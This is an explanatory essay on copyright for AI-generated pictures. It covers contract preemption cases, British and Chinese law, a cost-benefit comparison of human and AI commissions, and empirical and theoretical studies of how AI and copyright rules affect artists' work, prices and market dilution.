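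A contract that restricts copying of a picture with no copyright may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract law is mostly state law, so a court may treat a contract that says only "do not copy this" as an attempt to create a private copyright. Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims.

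The leading case for enforcing these contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the appeals court in Chicago decided in 1996. ProCD had combined more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database and sold it to consumers under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract affects only the people who make it. Someone who found the disc in the street would not have to obey the licence, so in his view the licence was not equivalent to copyright. He declined to say that copyright law could never override a contract.

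The appeals court in New York took a stricter approach in *ML Genius v. Google* in 2022. Genius, a lyrics website, did not own the copyright in the lyrics, but its terms forbade visitors to copy them commercially. It accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was complaining about copying, which copyright already regulates. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

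William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, raised another objection in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, the social network, had tried to use its terms of service to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling users' public posts. Alsup ruled that X could not use state law to control copying that Congress had left to the copyright system, especially when X did not own the posts.

Easterbrook is right that a contract with one buyer is much narrower than a copyright. His argument is weaker when a website makes every visitor accept the same terms, because those terms can then bind nearly everyone who would want to copy the picture. The New York court's approach avoids that problem, but it could also defeat a carefully negotiated deal between two businesses if the deal contained only a promise not to copy.

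The preemption section of the Copyright Act might not apply to wholly AI-generated pictures, because it covers "works of authorship" within the general subject matter of copyright. Courts have often applied it to unprotected material, such as facts in a database, as long as the material belongs to a work of that general kind. But a wholly AI-generated picture has no author, so the hotel could argue that it isn't a work of authorship. If that argument succeeded, the hotel could have more freedom to restrict copying of an AI picture than Genius had with song lyrics. The souvenir shop could answer with Alsup's reasoning that states should not restrict what federal law leaves free.

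Courts are more likely to enforce a promise to pay than a ban on copying. The New York court itself allowed a claim for payment over a television idea in *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal* (2012), because copyright does not include a right to be paid for an idea. If the hotel agreed to pay $3,000 for the lighthouse and knew that AI had made it, it probably couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that the picture was free to copy. For the same reason, a designer who wants a fee each time the client reuses a picture is better off writing that fee into the contract than relying on a ban on copying.

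### The same picture in Britain and China

Countries generally apply their own copyright law to copying within their borders. The souvenir shop may be free to sell its mugs in Florida but still face a claim if it ships them to London.

In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection for a computer-generated work to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI, art and global approaches to copyright law*, written after the Supreme Court's denial, suggests that this person would typically be the programmer, but that a user who gave enough direction might qualify instead. This matters to the hotel because a designer who isn't the author would have to get the copyright from the author before transferring it. Wording like OpenAI's "if any" could help here, although OpenAI has separate terms for users who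 live in Britain.

The provision is untested on modern generative AI and may conflict with the British requirement that artistic works be original. Originality usually means that a work reflects its author's own creative choices, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could reflect such choices. The government consulted on abolishing the provision in December 2024, but Penningtons Manches Cooper saw no sign of immediate reform in 2026.

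Chinese courts have decided disputes over the use of AI-generated pictures. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture of a young woman that a man surnamed Li had generated with Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li's choice of prompts and settings reflected his creative judgement, and awarded him 500 yuan, or about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the same picture.

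Other Chinese courts don't have to follow that ruling, and one has ruled against a user who showed too little creative input. A designer who hopes to rely on Chinese copyright should therefore keep the prompts, settings and intermediate versions. An American company that copies an AI picture because it has no copyright in the United States should check how the picture was made before using it in China or Britain.

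## Does the lack of copyright help human artists compete with AI?

Doctorow argued in 2023, in Pluralistic's *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain*, that the human authorship requirement protects creative workers. Whether he is right depends on how much clients will pay to stop other people from using a picture. They can be willing to pay thousands of dollars to protect a company mascot, but almost nothing to protect a picture that will be out of date tomorrow.

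### When is a human commission worth the extra price?

A client who pays an illustrator instead of using an image generator may get a better picture, and can get the copyright in all of it. The commission is worth its extra price when:

extra quality + expected loss from copying > price difference

Extra quality is how much more, in dollars, the client values the illustrator's picture than the AI picture. The expected loss is the chance that someone copies the AI picture, multiplied by what the client would then lose by not having copyright. If a trademark claim would stop the copier anyway, the client loses nothing by lacking copyright.

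Suppose a company wants a mascot that it will use for ten years (all the numbers here are invented). An illustrator charges $6,000, while generating a mascot takes $100 of staff time. The company values the illustrator's version $1,500 more. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that a competitor will copy an AI mascot, which would cost it $40,000, so the expected loss is $8,000. The illustrator's advantages are worth $9,500 in total, more than the $5,900 price difference, so the company should hire the illustrator.

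The illustrator in this example gets the job because of the human authorship requirement. If AI pictures could be copyrighted, the $8,000 would disappear, and $1,500 of extra quality would not justify paying $5,900 more.

The same company wants a picture for a social media post that it will use for one day. An illustrator charges $300 and AI costs $5. The human picture is worth $40 more to the company, and there is a 2% chance that someone would copy the AI picture, which would cost the company $100. The illustrator's advantages are worth $42, less than the $295 price difference, so the company would use AI whether or not AI pictures had copyright.

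The company's third option is to generate a picture and pay a designer to redraw parts of it. Copyright can cover the designer's changes if they are creative enough. The total in the table is the price plus the expected loss, minus the value of the extra quality, so the company should choose the option with the lowest total.

| Job and method | Price | Extra quality | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
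| Mascot, AI only | $100 | $0 | $8,000 | $8,100 |
| Mascot, AI with human edits | $1,200 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Mascot, human illustrator | $6,000 | $1,500 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Post, AI only | $5 | $0 | $2 | $7 |
| Post, AI with human edits | $60 | $15 | $1 | $46 |
| Post, human illustrator | $300 | $40 | $0 | $260 |

The edited mascot is now a better choice for the company than the fully human one. The human authorship requirement still creates paid work, but the company spends $1,200 instead of $6,000. This result depends on how much protection the edits provide. If the company still expected to lose more than $4,300 despite the edits, it would do better to commission the whole mascot from a human artist. This could happen if competitors mainly wanted the mascot's overall shape, which the AI produced.

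Whether the lack of copyright helps human artists depends as much on what clients believe as on the law. A company that has never heard of the human authorship requirement, or expects nobody to find out that it used AI, will ignore the expected loss from lacking copyright and choose on price and quality.

*Artists are losing work, wages, and hope*, an article about how employers and clients use AI, describes many jobs that resemble the one-day post. Artists in the article fear that clients will find AI pictures "good enough" even without copyright, especially for material the public never sees. A company has little reason to worry that competitors will copy a picture from an internal presentation.

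*The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) describes a similar divide across online freelancing. Workers with standard, interchangeable skills are struggling, while those who offer complex expertise are adapting. Its examples of typical freelance jobs include translation and speech editing as well as logo design, so copyright in pictures can't be the main cause of the divide.

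### Did AI pictures lose value when a court denied them copyright?

Most research on AI and artists measures the effect of making pictures faster and cheaper. *AI art in the gig economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) examines the effect of copyright. Its main result, as reported by Yang and Zhang (2024) in *Generative AI and Copyright*, is that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US district court declared AI-generated art uncopyrightable.

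This suggests that some buyers care about copyright and pay less when they can't get it. The Copyright Office was already refusing to register AI-generated pictures, so the ruling may have lowered prices by making more buyers aware of the rule.

But a fall in the price of AI art isn't necessarily good for human artists. Suppose an AI artist charges $500 for a picture and a human illustrator charges $800. A 32% cut brings the AI artist's price down to $340, so the saving from choosing AI grows from $300 to $460. Buyers who need to own the copyright have a better reason to hire the illustrator, but everyone else saves more by choosing AI. A buyer who valued the copyright at exactly the amount of the price cut is no more likely to hire a person than before.

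Yang and Zhang do not report how human illustrators' orders and prices changed after the ruling. The 32% figure is therefore evidence that copyright affects the value of AI pictures, but not that the lack of copyright brings human artists more work.

The freelance marketplace Fiverr welcomed the district court's ruling in Thaler's case. Its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said that the human element "imbues work with originality" (Fiverr, 2023). Fiverr makes money when people hire freelancers, so Kaufman had a commercial reason to promote the difference between human and AI work.

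### What happened when a stock library admitted AI pictures?

The best evidence on competition between AI and human pictures comes from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), in which Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock image platforms, with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the platform began accepting AI-generated pictures in some categories but not in others, where pictures containing brand names raised legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam compared how the two groups of categories changed, which should remove the effect of anything that affected the whole platform, such as a fall in advertising budgets.

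After the platform began allowing AI images, the number of active contributors per month rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%. Contributors who didn't use AI left at a rate of about 23%, or 230 a month, and the number of new images made without AI fell by about 800 a month. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

The platform charges the same for all images, so buyers did not switch to AI images to save money. It also requires visible AI labels, so buyers knew which images were made with AI. Goldberg and Lam think sales probably rose because the images were better. The variety of images grew by 28% to 35%, and their measure of the quality of new images rose by about 2%, partly because weaker human contributors had left.

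Goldberg and Lam did not test the effect of copyright, since the same rule applied to both groups of categories. Stock buyers also have less reason than most clients to care about copyright, because they usually get a non-exclusive licence and couldn't stop a competitor from using the same image even if a human had made it. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens when copyright gives human artists little advantage with buyers, but weak evidence about the market for mascots.

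A different legal rule may have helped some human artists. The platform requires a signed release from any recognisable person in a picture, which may be harder to get when AI generates the likeness. Far fewer human contributors left categories that mainly show people than left other categories. Goldberg and Lam think sellers are probably using the releases to set their pictures apart, although AI may also have been worse at producing pictures of people. Small, specialised categories were the most vulnerable, and production in some switched almost completely to AI.

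### Have artists lost work and income?

Studies of freelance work disagree, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of job. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) describes a study of more than 1.3 million job posts on a large freelancing platform up to July 2023. Posts for image-making jobs fell by 17%, while posts for manual-intensive work, the comparison group, stayed fairly steady. The data end a month before Judge Howell ruled against Thaler, so her decision can't have caused the fall, and the data can't show whether the decision slowed it.

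However, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) analyzed image-related jobs and suggested that the image generators of the time might not have been powerful enough to affect a wide range of online freelance work. Image generators have improved greatly since both studies, so neither is strong evidence about the market in 2026.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied a leading Chinese platform for commissioning art. A leaked image model had made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce, so the paper compared that style with others. It estimated that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. Established artists kept most of the market and gained the most.

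The three estimates can't all be simple totals, since 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would reduce revenue by about 20%. They may be averages calculated in different ways. Their direction still shows that artists who adopt AI can earn more even as the price of each picture falls. An artist who works entirely by hand and has to match the lower price would do much worse. These changes came from a fall in costs, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of copyright either.

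*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) examined employment and earnings in US artistic occupations by their exposure to generative AI. It found little evidence of harm to either after ChatGPT appeared, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already destroyed artists' livelihoods in general, but it may not reflect what is happening to illustrators. An analysis published by Gallup measures exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could perform or help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, and special effects artists and animators about 0.54. Language models mainly produce text, so a low score would not show that an occupation is safe from image generators. A stable average could also hide losses for people who draw cheap, quick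 pictures if other artists are earning more.

Even a small loss of work can matter to freelancers with little financial security. CREAATIF, a British project on AI and creative work, reports that 28% of freelancers in the creative industries said they could not stay in the sector without a partner's steady income. The figure doesn't show how much of this insecurity AI has caused.

### What would happen if AI pictures had copyright?

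Yang and Zhang built an economic model of this question. Each creator in the model can make a work by hand, make it with AI or make nothing. Creators differ in skill, which Yang and Zhang write as *x*, a number from 0 to 1. The expected profit from working by hand is:

β*x* − *c*ₕ

Here β is the share of a good work's value that its creator can collect under copyright, and *c*ₕ is the cost of making it by hand. More skilled creators are more likely to produce something good. The expected profit from using AI is:

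φβ[λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*] − *c*ₐ − *p*

*X* is the quality of the AI, *c*ₐ is the creator's own cost and *p* is the price of the AI service. λ is how much the result depends on the AI rather than the creator's skill. φ measures copyright protection for AI works, and at φ = 1 they get the same protection as human works. φ stays above zero even without copyright, because people can still earn something by selling AI works directly.

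The most skilled creators work by hand, because AI adds less to what they can do. Those with less skill use AI, and the least skilled may make nothing. Raising φ makes AI more profitable, so more people use it. With the values in Yang and Zhang's illustrations (β = 0.6, λ = 0.6, *X* = 0.4, *c*ₕ = 0.3, *c*ₐ = 0.05 and a free AI service), about 44% of creators work by hand when φ is 0.3, 26% when φ is 0.6, and none when φ is 1. These figures show how strongly copyright for AI works could affect the choice, but they are not estimates of the real market.

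Yang and Zhang found that stronger copyright protection always raises creators' combined income when AI developers have plenty of existing work to train on. It can harm consumers, because creators keep more of each work's value and some creators switch from good human work to cheaper, worse AI work. But it can also benefit consumers by encouraging more works and better AI.

The results change when developers run short of training material. If developers can train on human work for free, protecting AI works leads fewer people to work by hand, which leaves less new material and makes later AI worse. If developers have to pay, protection also makes better AI more valuable, so they want to buy more human work to train it, which could help human artists.

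The model adds together the incomes of people who use AI and people who don't, so a rise in the total doesn't mean that illustrators who draw by hand are better off. Their profit from selling a work in the model, β*x* − *c*ₕ, doesn't depend on how many AI works are on sale, so Yang and Zhang left out the competition that Goldberg and Lam observed. If they had included it, copyright for AI pictures would probably have hurt people who kept drawing by hand, by attracting more competitors. That supports Doctorow's side of the argument, but it isn't a result of the model.

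Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market in which AI makes content almost free to produce. In their model, cheap AI work takes over part of the market and human work survives in another part, with a gap in the middle of the quality range. This split resembles the contrast between the one-day post and the mascot, but they attribute it to the fall in costs. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) examines whether existing ideas of copyright suit generative AI at all, and notes that economic theory on the subject is still limited.

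### Could free AI pictures undercut artists even more?

The lack of copyright could also hurt human artists, because anyone can reuse an AI-generated picture without paying. Suppose someone spends $2,000 worth of time generating and choosing a set of fantasy landscapes. With copyright, they could charge game studios to use the pictures. Without it, a studio that finds them online can use them for free, and an illustrator who paints landscapes has to compete with them. The pictures don't wear out, so the free supply keeps growing.

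This is a disadvantage, but probably a small one for simple pictures. Generating a new picture of a heron costs so little that copying an old one saves almost nothing, and finding a suitable one may take longer than making a new one. The illustrator would face nearly the same competition if AI pictures were copyrighted.

Free reuse matters more for AI pictures that take a lot of work to make. But people have less reason to spend $2,000 on making landscapes if they expect others to copy them, as Yang and Zhang's model predicts. The lack of copyright therefore makes existing AI pictures cheaper and may reduce the number of ambitious new ones. No study described here measures which effect is larger. Human artists can also use the free pictures, for example as backgrounds for their own figures.

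### Market dilution

Some creators hope to get money from AI developers by arguing that a flood of AI works harms the market for human ones, even when no single AI work copies a human one. This theory, called market dilution, is part of the dispute over copying works to train AI. When judges decide whether copying was fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original work. If dilution counts as such an effect, a developer could lose its fair use defence because its system produces so many competing works.

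Judge Vince Chhabria supported the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors, in June 2025. He gave the example, reported by Publishers Weekly, of a company that trains a system on biographies and can then generate endless new ones. He thought Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson might survive the competition, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales. The plaintiffs still lost because he found their evidence on this point "so weak that it does not move the needle". In a passage quoted in Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*, he predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win".

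The Copyright Office also endorsed the theory in a pre-publication report on AI training, but acknowledged that it was "uncharted territory". A serious objection is that copyright doesn't normally protect anyone from competitors who make their own work. An art student can learn from an illustrator's drawings and take the illustrator's clients without infringing copyright. Supporters can reply that no student could produce enough pictures to flood a whole market.

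Law360's *IP Notebook* calls dilution an unsettled theory, and National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the authors' case against Meta was still active at the end of July 2026.

Plaintiffs now have better evidence than those in *Kadrey* did, at least for books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

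Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. That comparison may exaggerate the problem, because it counts older books that sell only a few copies. Their comparison of new books is more convincing. For books with no detected AI text, revenue around launch fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common.

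Dilution would produce this pattern, but the study is observational, so something else could have reduced human authors' sales. The closest equivalent for pictures is the stock library Goldberg and Lam studied. Its human contributors sold fewer images after AI arrived, which would help visual artists argue dilution.

The books also suggest that denying copyright may not keep AI work off the market. AI-generated text has no more copyright protection than AI-generated pictures, yet people published it in large quantities. The most successful author name had $1.7 million in gross sales from eight books with substantial AI text. None of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, so a rival publisher could not easily have known which ones were safe to copy.

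Market dilution would not help artists sue clients who replace them with AI. Weld (2025) reported in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* that an artist sued Hachette in June 2025. His suit failed in July 2026 because he had not shown that Hachette's book covers were substantially similar to his own art. A client who uses an AI picture instead of commissioning an artist does not infringe the artist's copyright unless the picture copies the artist's own expression.

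### Do buyers pay more for human-made pictures?

Artists could also compete by proving that a person made their work. A "human-made" label would appeal to buyers who value human work for its own sake, including people who hang a picture at home and don't care about copyright. In the buyer's calculation, the label adds to the work's extra quality, while copyright reduces the expected loss from copying.

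There is some evidence that people prefer human art when they know where it came from. De Cooman, in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market*, cites research in which viewers gave art lower aesthetic ratings when told that a machine had helped make it. De Cooman also notes that *The Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated picture, sold at auction for more than 43 times its highest estimate, but that such results seem to be becoming rarer. This suggests that early buyers were paying partly for novelty.

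A higher rating doesn't necessarily bring a higher price, however. On the platform Goldberg and Lam studied, buyers could see which images were AI-generated and could have chosen human-made ones at no extra cost, but sales of human-made images still fell. This suggests that businesses buying stock images don't generally prefer human work, though art collectors and companies whose customers dislike AI may still prefer it.

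Labels also have to be believable. If buyers can't tell human and AI pictures apart, a dishonest seller can label AI pictures as human-made, and buyers will stop paying extra for the label. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human work, credible proof of origin and enforceable labels become economically important.

A copyright registration is weak proof that a human made the work, since the Copyright Office relies on applicants' honesty. Clients would learn more from early sketches or a recording of the illustrator at work.
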